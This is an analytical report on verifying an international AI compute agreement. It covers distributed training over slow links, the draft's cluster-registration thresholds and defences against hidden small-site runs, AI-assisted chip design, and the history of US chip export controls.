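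The original method also left chips idle while the whole model crossed the link at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) changed the method in three ways. Sites exchange one slice of the model at a time, keep training while it is in transit, and send each weight update in 4 bits. In simulations, links of 1 to 5 gigabits a second kept the chips computing 95% of the time, while ordinary training needed 100 to 300 gigabits a second to do the same. Larger models didn't need much faster links, because each training step takes longer and leaves more time for the exchange. However, the real training runs used only two copies of the model. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested training during the exchange without the other two changes, and both runs became unstable and failed within about 900 steps. Sending the model in slices may keep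 the full method stable.

A bigger concern is that a model loses quality as the number of copies grows. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using up to eight copies. With eight copies, the prediction error was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model and 1.1% higher for the largest. Formulas fitted to these results made accurate predictions for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters.

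Error falls slowly as compute increases, so making up for a 1.1% higher error takes a lot of extra compute. Epoch AI calculates that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If the same loss recurred with every further eightfold increase in copies, a run with 10,000 copies would need six times as much compute as a run at one site.

Google has its own reasons to develop these methods, including keeping training running when chips fail. If each of 1.2 million chips fails once a year, one fails about every 26 seconds, and in ordinary training each failure interrupts all the other chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each group of chips continues at its own pace while a central program merges slices of the model from whichever groups are ready. In simulations of failures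 at that scale, eight groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can drop failed chips and continue. Models with up to 9 billion parameters trained this way performed about as well as conventionally trained ones.

Groups can also use different generations of chips, join a run late or drop out. This helps Google get more work out of old hardware. The same flexibility makes an inspector's job harder, because chips without verification functions can contribute to a run alongside newer ones, and closing one site doesn't stop the training.

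Reinforcement learning depends even less on fast links than pre-training does, because the chips that write answers need only an occasional fresh copy of the model. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in different places to write answers for its INTELLECT-2 model, according to Epoch AI. These machines used four times as much compute as the chips that updated the model. If reinforcement learning comes to dominate training, much of the work will no longer need to be in one building.

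### Covenant-72B and the frontier

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026, *Covenant-72B*) trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters, in the largest pre-training run over the internet that they know of. Anyone with suitable hardware could take part. At most 20 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run. A program tested whether samples of the contributions improved the model, and a blockchain coordinated the rewards.

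Participants sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes and saved the rest to add to the next round. Each change sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so each group of 4,096 needed 896 bits instead of 131,072, a compression of about 146x. The chips computed for 20 minutes, then exchanged changes for 70 seconds, so they spent about 94.5% of the time computing.

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, while Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6% after training on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did worse on several other tests, and the comparison is rough because the two models were trained on different data. Still, training over the internet can now produce a model about as good as a conventionally trained one of similar size from three years earlier.

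Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about half the draft agreement's limit of 10^24. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed training runs over the internet had used 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in internet runs had been growing about 20x a year, and the compute used in frontier runs about 5x. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

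Epoch AI doesn't expect the trend to last that long, because the networks would run out of chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have supplied about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, worth about $30 billion, might supply 3 × 10^27. From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that training runs over the internet could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and concludes that they won't reach the frontier this decade. It expects the current growth rate to last three to six years, but this seems too long, because at 20x a year, runs would grow 5,000-fold in less than three years.

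The forecast is about volunteers and small companies, but a government could simply buy the chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes decentralised training, in which a community pools its computers, from distributed training, in which a run spans several clusters. A distributed run can still be easy to notice. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes one that draws 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites, each using about as much power as a large aluminium smelter. Verifiers have more reason to worry about a single organisation with a great many small sites.

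### The 16-chip rule

The draft agreement would require the registration and monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together over a network. Covenant-72B's participants each had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, with roughly the computing power of 18 H100s, so each would have had to register even if its chips were counted separately.

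MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that 25 gigabits a second is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. The drafters chose this speed assuming that slower links were impractical for training, which seems out of date given Streaming DiLoCo and Covenant-72B. The draft would still forbid a training run split across small sites, but an inspector who found one site might struggle to prove that it was part of a larger run.

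The MIRI study *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that modelled runs on sites below the registration threshold could exceed existing and proposed training limits, though at a higher cost than training in one place.

The finding extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. Covenant-72B provides some support at a larger model size, and its compression worked better than Rahman had first assumed. But it never combined more than 20 contributions at once, so it is little help in predicting what happens with hundreds. Drift between copies wastes more compute than anything else in most of the modelled runs, and it is also the least tested part of Rahman's model. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough high-quality text and is willing to train for up to two years, and both assumptions make cheating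 look easier. On the other hand, Rahman's model leaves out future improvements in distributed training.

Ansari describes a broader objection from Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. Ansari thinks that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. That would be a serious problem for monitoring that relies on satellite images and power readings, but less of a problem for records of who bought the chips. Kryś and colleagues also conclude that distributed training makes runs harder to detect and shut down, but that export controls remain relevant.

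### Finding small sites

Rahman rates six possible defences, separately for states and for other groups, and recommends four of them. The last column shows the burden on people who are not doing distributed training.

| Defence | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
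| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet bandwidth (not recommended) | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic (not recommended) | Very low | Very low | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement. No defence rates better than medium against a state, so an agreement between the United States and China would have to combine several.

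A chip registry works better against a scattered run than a concentrated one, because a scattered run wastes compute and so needs more chips for the same result. Under the draft, governments would begin by finding and tracking a very large share of existing chips. Location checks could then show whether registered chips had moved.

As with location checks, a nearly complete registry could still miss enough chips for a small run. Covenant-72B's 20 participants had roughly 360 H100-equivalents in total if each had the minimum. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, so the run used around 0.002% of them. A registry that missed 1% of the world's chips would leave out enough for more than 400 such runs. The same registry would protect much better against a frontier run, which needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

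Rahman also considers a function that would let a chip communicate at high speed only with an approved group of other chips, and says it would block the traffic DiLoCo needs. This seems optimistic because DiLoCo was designed to avoid high-speed communication. To block its traffic, the function would have to restrict slow links too. Existing chips don't have this function, and many can't get it through an update.

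The memory limit closes a gap in the registration rule, which counted only computing power. A site also needs enough memory to hold the model it trains, and some chips have far more memory than others of similar speed. MIRI has therefore changed the draft so that a cluster must register if it exceeds either the computing power of 16 H100s or their combined 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory.

With less memory per site, a developer has to train a smaller model on more data than is efficient, or split the model between sites and send much more over the internet. Rahman estimates that the limit would require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. MIRI first said that the limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model, but Rahman later estimated an increase of roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. A government could afford that, but may find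 it harder to hide five times as many sites. Most honest users would not notice the limit, because ordinary research workstations and standard eight-chip H100 servers are well below it.

Using more sites also means more people know about the project, since someone has to buy, install and repair the equipment. If each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting the project, the chance that nobody does is about 61% with 50 people but less than 1% with 500. The chances aren't really independent, because a government can vet its staff and punish informants. This is presumably why whistleblower programmes get high ratings for use against companies but low ratings for use against states. AI systems could run the software with fewer engineers, but they couldn't yet replace the technicians who install the servers.

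Whistleblower rewards need no new hardware. The American programme for securities fraud pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports, and Rahman suggests extending them to reports of unauthorised training.

Challenge inspections are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The United States and Russia made 18 a year to each other's nuclear facilities under an arrangement that began in 2011. At that rate, inspectors would have almost no chance of finding small sites at random, so they would need leads from informants, the chip registry or financial records. Inspecting one site might turn up evidence about the others. But with newer methods, training can continue after losing a site, so Rahman recommends inspecting all suspected sites at the same time.

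Ordinary intelligence work could supply many of those leads. Large chip purchases by private companies are fairly easy to trace in a market economy, and auditors already look for people who split payments to stay under reporting limits. A government buying from its own chipmakers would leave fewer records that foreigners could check.

### How long a slow run stays useful

A group that can gather only a few chips could try to make up for it by training for longer. But a developer who waits can start with better chips, better methods and more money, and may overtake a run that began earlier. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth starting:

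*T* = 1/(*g*_H + *g*_S + *g*_I)

Here *g*_H, *g*_S and *g*_I are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, each as a natural logarithm, and *g* is their sum. The formula assumes that a run has to finish on a fixed date and keeps the chips, methods and budget it started with. A run that starts *T* years before that date works at e^(−*gT*) times the speed of a run starting on the date itself, but it has *T* years to work. Its total output is proportional to *T*e^(−*gT*), which is greatest when *T* = 1/*g*.

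At recent rates, hardware improves 1.37x a year, software improves 3x and spending grows 3.5x. The natural logarithms are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, so *T* is 1/2.67 years, or about 4.5 months. If automated research raised software progress to 10x a year, *T* would fall to about 3 months. The formula makes *T* a little too low for the newest methods, which let a developer add chips during a run. If a developer could keep adding the latest chips and increasing the budget, similar reasoning gives a limit of about 7 months at today's rates.

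Faster research therefore makes slow runs obsolete sooner, even as it lowers the compute they need. A cheat trying to keep up with the leading developers has a third less time, so the same chips supply a third less compute before the run falls behind. But a cheat that wants one particular dangerous capability can still benefit, even if others have something better. After a year at 10x instead of 3x, that capability takes less than a third of the compute it would otherwise have needed, which more than makes up for the shorter run.

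An agreement that slowed research would have the opposite effect. Rahman assumes that under the draft, hardware would improve by 6% a year, software by 50% and spending by 3%, which makes *T* about 740 days. A secret run could then last two years without becoming obsolete, but inspectors would have that long to find it. If they had a 5% chance of finding it each month, it would have about a 79% chance of going undetected for 4.5 months but only a 29% chance for 740 days. If automated researchers kept improving software 10x a year despite the agreement, *T* would be only about 5 months, and a cheat would have less reason to risk a long run.

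## AI-assisted chip design

Even a secret training run spread over many small sites needs existing chips. But AI can help design new chips, which could leave out a verification function or make an existing one inaccurate. Compliance with an agreement would be hard to verify if new chips reached data centres faster than engineers and governments could specify checks for them.

AI may already be fast enough at the design stage. OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had helped it take its first AI chip, Jalapeño, from initial design to the factory in nine months. CNAS estimated that adding protection against hardware attacks to commercial chips would take 18 months to 4 years. But going from a finished design to a data centre full of chips still takes a long time.

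### From an idea to a data centre

Engineers first choose the chip's main parts and how data will move between them (architecture). They then write code that describes the circuits (logic design), check it in simulation, and work out where each component and wire will go (layout). They send the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes the first chips, and a packaging plant joins them to their memory. Engineers test them, usually order a corrected version, and only then start volume production.

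*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) says that a leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months to reach the market. Their later paper gives the same time range for reaching tape-out, an earlier stage, so the range is only a rough guide.

*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives a more precise timeline for the period after tape-out, which was in November 2025. By late August 2026, engineers had been testing real chips for about three months, and a revised version was in the factory. Production should grow during 2027, with most of the output at the end of the year. Shan, Xie and Nanos count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, so OpenAI's nine months are probably counted from a later date.

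The table combines these dates with an assumed 24-month design phase. The division of that phase into stages is also assumed, except for the share spent on checking. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey by a maker of chip-design software, puts that share at about half of project time. In practice, the stages overlap.

| Stage | Months | Does AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
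| Architecture | 4 | A little, since people still make the main choices |
| Logic design | 4 | Yes |
| Checking the design | 12 | Partly |
| Layout | 4 | Yes |
| Making and packaging the first chips | 6 | Hardly |
| Testing and a corrected version | 8 | Only the engineers' part |
| Growth to volume production and delivery | 11 | Hardly |

The whole cycle takes 49 months. If AI halves the design time and everything else stays fixed, it takes 37 months, which is 24% shorter. More generally, if design takes up a share *s* of the cycle and becomes *k* times as fast, the new cycle lasts

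(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

of the old one. Even instant design would leave 25 months between the idea and the bulk of the chips. The saving is larger for the first chips in use. OpenAI planned to begin deployment by the end of 2026, about 13 months after tape-out, so halving a 24-month design phase would cut the time to first deployment from 37 months to 25, or by 32%.

AI could save more time by catching mistakes before tape-out. If better checking cut the eight months of testing and correction to two, the cycle with halved design time would fall to 31 months. There is little sign of such an improvement yet. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips said their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. The reason for the drop can't be determined from the survey. Chips have become more complicated,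 so AI may be helping, but not enough to offset the added complexity.

### What AI has designed so far

The best-known example is Google's AlphaChip, which arranges blocks of circuitry during layout. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced the method, in which a program improves by practicing on earlier chips. The paper claimed layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. Google has used AlphaChip in three generations of its AI chip, the TPU.

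Other researchers dispute how good AlphaChip is. *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) called such scepticism unfounded. A later revision of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) tested AlphaChip both trained from scratch and starting from the trained version Google released. On a test chip with 532 large blocks, simulated annealing, a decades-old search method, found better layouts than AlphaChip with a fraction of the time and computing resources. Its authors knew of no published outside reproduction of Google's claims as of November 2025. Google's production use shows that AlphaChip works, but not that it beats the alternatives. The dispute hardly matters for the length of a chip cycle, because both methods automate the same step.

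Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve, its system that writes and tests code, had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU, and that the new circuit had to pass checks for correctness. By May 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), engineers were using the system regularly in TPU design. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* describes a Berkeley system built on AlphaEvolve that designs rules for which data a processor keeps in its fast memory. In two days, the Berkeley system found a rule 5.3% faster than the previous best on Google's workloads. On a heavily studied standard test, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%.

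OpenAI reports that AI improved one of Jalapeño's multipliers by 56% compared with human designs, but reduced the area of the matrix units by only 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. People were still responsible for the architecture. Shan and colleagues accept that AI sped up the project, but they also credit a strong team, heavy spending and pragmatic decisions, so AI alone can't explain why it took only nine months.

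Start-ups have automated more of the work on much simpler chips. In December 2025, a system from the start-up Verkor turned a 219-word description of a small processor into a finished layout in 12 hours. The design was roughly as fast as a cheap Intel processor from 2011. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) then reports using newer models on tasks 80 times as large. Google announced TurboQuant, a method for compressing a language model's working memory, on 24 March 2026. By 7 May, Verkor's system had designed a circuit that performs it, in 80 hours.

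In late August, the start-up Architect Labs announced Redwood, a small AI chip. Two people wrote the specification, and AI produced and checked the logic in under two weeks. The Russian technology site iXBT reports that the system could deliver a new version within 48 hours of a change to the specification. But Redwood exists only on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire with software. There it produced 12.1 tokens a second, compared with 28 for a small Nvidia computer. The claimed 3.4-fold advantage in performance per watt is a projection for a manufactured version.

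These projects still relied on people to decide what to build. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), AI agents wrote and checked the design, but a person set the goals, suggested the main architectural changes, approved the work and decided when to stop. Such tools are now reaching ordinary chip firms. Synopsys, a leading maker of chip-design software, plans to release a platform with seven specialised agents by the end of 2026, according to Downing's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (2026). Huxiu's trade article *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) reports that AI is cutting design cycles from 18 to 24 months to less than a year. Jalapeño fits that claim, but one well-funded project does not establish an industry average.

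### More capacity per chip

Better designs let each chip do more work, which weakens rules and estimates based on chip count or power use. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the Jalapeño chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the older Nvidia systems it was compared with. A verifier who used those systems to estimate a Jalapeño site's output from its power use would get a figure a third to almost a half too low. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips would be a fairer comparison for Jalapeño, but the verifier would also underestimate the output of a site that ran Rubin chips.

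A register can account for this by recording computing power as well as the number of chips. The revised Jalapeño can perform 13.4 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second. If each counts as a quarter of a 16-bit operation, one Jalapeño equals a little over three H100s, and five would exceed the 16-H100 limit for unregistered clusters in MIRI's draft agreement. Inspectors would need to keep this conversion up to date, but they wouldn't need new hardware.

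### Chips that existing checks do not fit

A new architecture is harder to accommodate. Verkor's TurboQuant circuit needs one-sixteenth as many multiplications in the innermost part of one calculation. A correctly working meter that counted multiplications would record much less activity for the same result. An agreement could assign such circuits an equivalent number of ordinary operations, but engineers from both governments would have to agree on the conversion each time.

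Classifiers have a similar problem. Rahman and Tajdari trained theirs on Nvidia GPUs, and Kimpson's detector for declared work needs recordings from the kind of chip it will monitor. Jalapeño has different cores, memory and network connections, so its power use during the same job may differ. Inspectors would need new recordings before they could trust the alarms. Sampled re-runs also need the new chips in the neutral data centre, because different hardware can round numbers differently. Location checks are less sensitive to hardware changes, since a chip only needs a key and a way to sign a random number.

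Specialisation could make some checks easier. Google's next TPUs come in separate versions for training and inference (Vahdat, *Our eighth generation TPUs*). If inference chips really couldn't train large models, inspectors could learn a lot just by counting the training chips.

Jalapeño is a reason for caution about that approach. OpenAI designed it for inference, but Shan and colleagues saw it run a fluid simulation and the video game Doom, and up to 2,048 of the chips can work together on one fast network. This doesn't prove that it would be good at training, but AI is making it easier to write software for purposes a chip's designers did not plan for. OpenAI used its models to get three additional language models running well on Jalapeño within two months. Inference chips can also generate the answers for reinforcement learning without modification. Inspectors should therefore test what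 a chip can do before giving it lighter treatment.

### More designers, but few factories

Cheaper design could also increase the number of firms that decide what goes into a chip. Most of OpenAI's rivals have their own chips or are reportedly developing them, and Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it wanted an in-house design effort, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* (Li, 2026) describes a start-up that hopes autonomous design will give custom chips to customers who could never have designed their own. An agreement that relied on Nvidia to build in verification would not cover any of these chips.

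The new designers still need a manufacturer. OpenAI depends on Broadcom to turn its Jalapeño design into something TSMC can make, and on TSMC to make it. According to Krishna and colleagues, the masks used to print a chip's patterns alone cost more than $30 million for TSMC's most advanced process, before the factory makes any chips for sale. Governments could require factories to refuse any AI chip without an approved verification function, and this rule would be no harder to apply if many more companies designed chips. Inspectors could look for the function in the layout file before the factory made the masks.

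That would not stop a state with its own factories, and AI design tools could help it get more out of older manufacturing equipment. It would also have to catch up in other ways. Huxiu points out that most real chip designs, and the experience behind them, remain inside chip companies. A state with established chip firms would have an advantage over one that had only bought an AI model.

AI-written circuits may also be harder to inspect. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, called the AlphaEvolve circuit "counterintuitive". Mathematical checks can show that two circuits produce the same outputs, but a rival government would also want to know that a verification function had no hidden bypass. If people can't easily follow the design, they will depend more on the software that examines it.

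### Each generation is a chance to add a check

Faster design also helps people who want verification. OpenAI is developing Jalapeño's second generation and planning a third. Engineers also improved the chip's tracing, which records what the chip is doing, between the first version and the revision that was in the factory by August 2026. This tracing is for debugging, not for convincing a foreign government, but the change shows that engineers can improve monitoring without waiting for an entirely new chip.

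AI can also design parts of a verification mechanism. Verkor's system produced an encryption circuit that, in a simulated design, could handle more than 400 gigabits a second. In another test, it added a function to an existing network switch so that the switch could combine data from several chips during training. Both skills are relevant to verification, because a guarantee processor needs fast encryption and a network tap needs to fit around existing equipment. However, Verkor checked the circuits with ordinary test data, while a verification function has to withstand an owner's attempts to defeat it.

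The effect of a faster design cycle depends on whether the verification function is ready. If a chip firm starts a new generation every two years, a function that takes four years to develop misses two generations. If AI shortens the interval to one year, the function misses four. But once the function is ready, it can go into a new design within one year instead of two. Governments would do better to agree on a standard block and its connections in advance than to negotiate a new check for each chip. A separate guarantee processor suits this approach, although its firmware would still have to interpret each new chip's instructions.

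### Software, chip technology and chip production

Forethought distinguishes the software feedback loop described earlier from two hardware loops. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, which then run more or better AI. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots help build more chips and the factories that make them.

AlphaEvolve has contributed to both the software and chip-technology loops. According to Google Cloud, it sped up an important program in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Google could use that improvement on chips it already had, but a circuit that AlphaEvolve improved had to wait for a new TPU. A year after first reporting the circuit, Google DeepMind still described the chips it was meant for as "next-generation".

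Software would improve much more than hardware in the time it takes to bring a new chip into volume production. During the 25 months between tape-out and the bulk of Jalapeño's output, algorithmic progress of 3x a year would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 10. Hardware efficiency would rise by a factor of 1.9 at the recent rate of 1.37x a year, or by 3.7 if AI doubled the pace of progress. A verifier should therefore worry more about better training methods than about better chips, at least for the first few years of an agreement.

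One objection is that the loops are hard to separate. Better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps chip designers work faster. Software can also improve a chip's performance after the chip leaves the factory. Jalapeño's throughput more than doubled at some settings in less than two weeks, without any change to the silicon. FPGAs blur the distinction further because they can be running a new circuit within days. However, Redwood's results suggest FPGAs are too slow to replace ordinary AI chips.

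A second objection is that "chip technology" includes both design and manufacturing, which advance at very different speeds. A new design can use an existing factory process, while a new process may need years of experiments and new machines. Designers can get only so much from the same process, as the 18 days spent on a 0.9% gain suggest. After the easy gains, further progress would depend more on manufacturing, where AI can't rely on simulation alone.

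Chip production is likely to be the slowest loop, because even a robot workforce would have to build factories, install equipment and find electricity. It would also be the easiest for inspectors to notice. It could still have the largest effect eventually, since inspectors would have ten times as many chips to track if factory output rose tenfold, whatever the chips' design.

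## Export rules on chips and chipmaking tools

If chip production is the slowest part of AI to change, rules about chips and chip factories should last longer than rules about training. No agreement has tested this, but US limits on AI chip exports to China, in place since October 2022, provide the longest record of such rules. Export rules are harder to enforce than an agreement because China never accepted them and has strong reasons to get around them. But they should be easier to update because the United States can change them without China's consent.

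### The 2022 limits and the chips built to fit them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes export rules, announced the first limits on 7 October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The limits on chips took effect two weeks later, and BIS said it would presume against granting most licences.

A chip needed a licence for China if it reached two limits at once. The first was a calculating speed of 4,800, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. The second was on the speed of its connections to other chips, which matter most for training. *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), a note by the law firm Covington, gives this limit as 600 gigabytes a second to and from other chips.

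The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by getting below one. Its A100 was just over the limit on calculating speed and exactly at the limit on connection speed. In early November 2022, a month after the announcement, Nvidia revealed the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had connections of 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, an H100 with slower connections, followed in March 2023. Its calculating speed was more than three times the limit.

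The Chinese company DeepSeek then made the slower connections matter less. It reported training DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s with software that overlapped communication and calculation, so the chips spent little time waiting. The limit on connections therefore failed twice, because Nvidia designed around it and DeepSeek then found a better way to train.

### Performance, density and the H20

BIS announced a rewrite in October 2023. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November, replaced the old limits with simpler ones and extended the controls to many more countries. The new limits ignored connections and used two other measures:

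total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres

An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, regardless of how fast its connections to other chips were. The density measure was meant to stop designers from splitting one large chip into several small ones, each under the limit. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. A lower tier, with a lighter procedure for some buyers, started at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

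Details of the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, were public before the rule took effect, and Nvidia was taking orders for it by early 2024. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, which put it just outside both tiers.

The new rule reduced what China could buy, because the H20 had 15% of the H100's TPP. But the H20's memory was faster, at 4 terabytes a second compared with the H100's 3.35. When a model writes text, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory at every step, so memory speed is often a tighter limit than calculation speed. The H20 was therefore poor for pre-training but good for answering questions and for the answer-writing part of reinforcement learning. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence, based on the speed of its memory and connections.

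### Reversals without a new chip

Several later changes had nothing to do with engineering. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. In May the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule, and it never enforced it. In July it reversed the restriction it had placed on the H20 chip about three months earlier.

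The Affiliates Rule of 30 September 2025 extended trade blacklists to affiliates of the listed companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year that November.

The H200 is a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Its TPP is the same as the H100's, more than three times the 2023 limit, and until 15 January 2026 BIS reviewed licence applications for it with a presumption of denial. On that date, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second, including the H200. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of those to American customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples of every batch.

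BIS could reply that the frontier had moved, since Nvidia was already selling the more advanced Blackwell chips. That reply is fair if the aim is to preserve an American lead, but not if it is to keep a certain capability out of reach, because an H200 can still do everything it could in 2023. Eastland reports that Nvidia has already stopped selling licensed H200s. Congress may also pass the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

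### South-East Asia and rented chips

Chinese companies could also legally rent foreign chips that they were not allowed to import, although the 2023 rule covered their foreign subsidiaries (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The Institute for Progress estimates that rented foreign chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

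The US Commerce Department tightened its chip export rules on 16 November 2026. The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* reports that exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence unless an American company will operate the chips. Foreign data centres also need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* puts the threshold for these rentals at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. Data centres that already have such customers get 90 days to obtain a licence, according to CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia*.

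The 12 million limit equals about 760 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would take 38 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the training limit in MIRI's draft agreement, and just over a year to reach 10^25. The rule therefore includes a compute threshold, which, like any other, will become outdated as training methods improve. A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated companies, and no single company would necessarily notice.

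Chinese companies had created the need for the rule, but its timing was political. Officials had long known about the problem. Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* described a draft rule on exports to those two countries in July 2025, 16 months before the final rule. The final rule appeared days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over his links to a suspected Chinese spy, and just before Trump met Xi.

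### How many months each rule lasted

The table counts from the announcement of each rule.

| Rule | Compliant product | Changed or withdrawn | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of October 2022 | A800 after 1 month, H800 after 5 | Rewritten after 12 months | Engineering |
| Limits of October 2023 | H20 on order after about 4 months | H20 licence required after 18 months | Engineering |
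| Presumption against licences for H200-class chips, October 2023 | None needed | Relaxed after 27 months | Politics |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | None needed | Dropped after 4 months | Politics |
| H20 licence requirement, April 2025 | None before the reversal | Reversed after 3 months | Politics |
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | None needed | Suspended after 6 weeks | Politics |

Except for the H200 policy, the rules that political decisions ended did not last as long as the rules that engineers got around. The two causes overlap somewhat, because a government always chooses whether to respond to a new product. A verification scheme that depended on one government's trade policy could disappear in six weeks, even if its hardware were excellent.

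The first two rows also show how long a rule can stay in force after it has stopped working as intended. The 2022 limits stayed unchanged for 11 months after the A800 appeared, and the 2023 limits for about 14 months after Nvidia began taking orders for the H20. Most of the delay was on the government's side. Nvidia produced the A800 in weeks by slowing the connections on an existing design, so automated research would not have shortened that work by much.

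ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that BIS updated its chip controls about once a year from October 2022, then made no substantial update between December 2024 and June 2026. To keep up with engineers, a government would have to revise its rules more often than that, and two governments would also have to agree on every revision.

### Machines that China can't buy

Rules on chipmaking tools have changed less. Chip factories print circuit patterns with lithography machines, which can print finer patterns by using light of a shorter wavelength. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them. The Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapse in 2019, and ASML has never delivered one there. That ban has lasted about seven years, through three American presidencies.

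China has many of ASML's older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometres. The better ones, called immersion machines, shine the light through water to sharpen the image. A factory can print finer patterns with these immersion machines by exposing the same layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time. This takes longer, and each extra exposure adds a chance of an error that ruins the chip.

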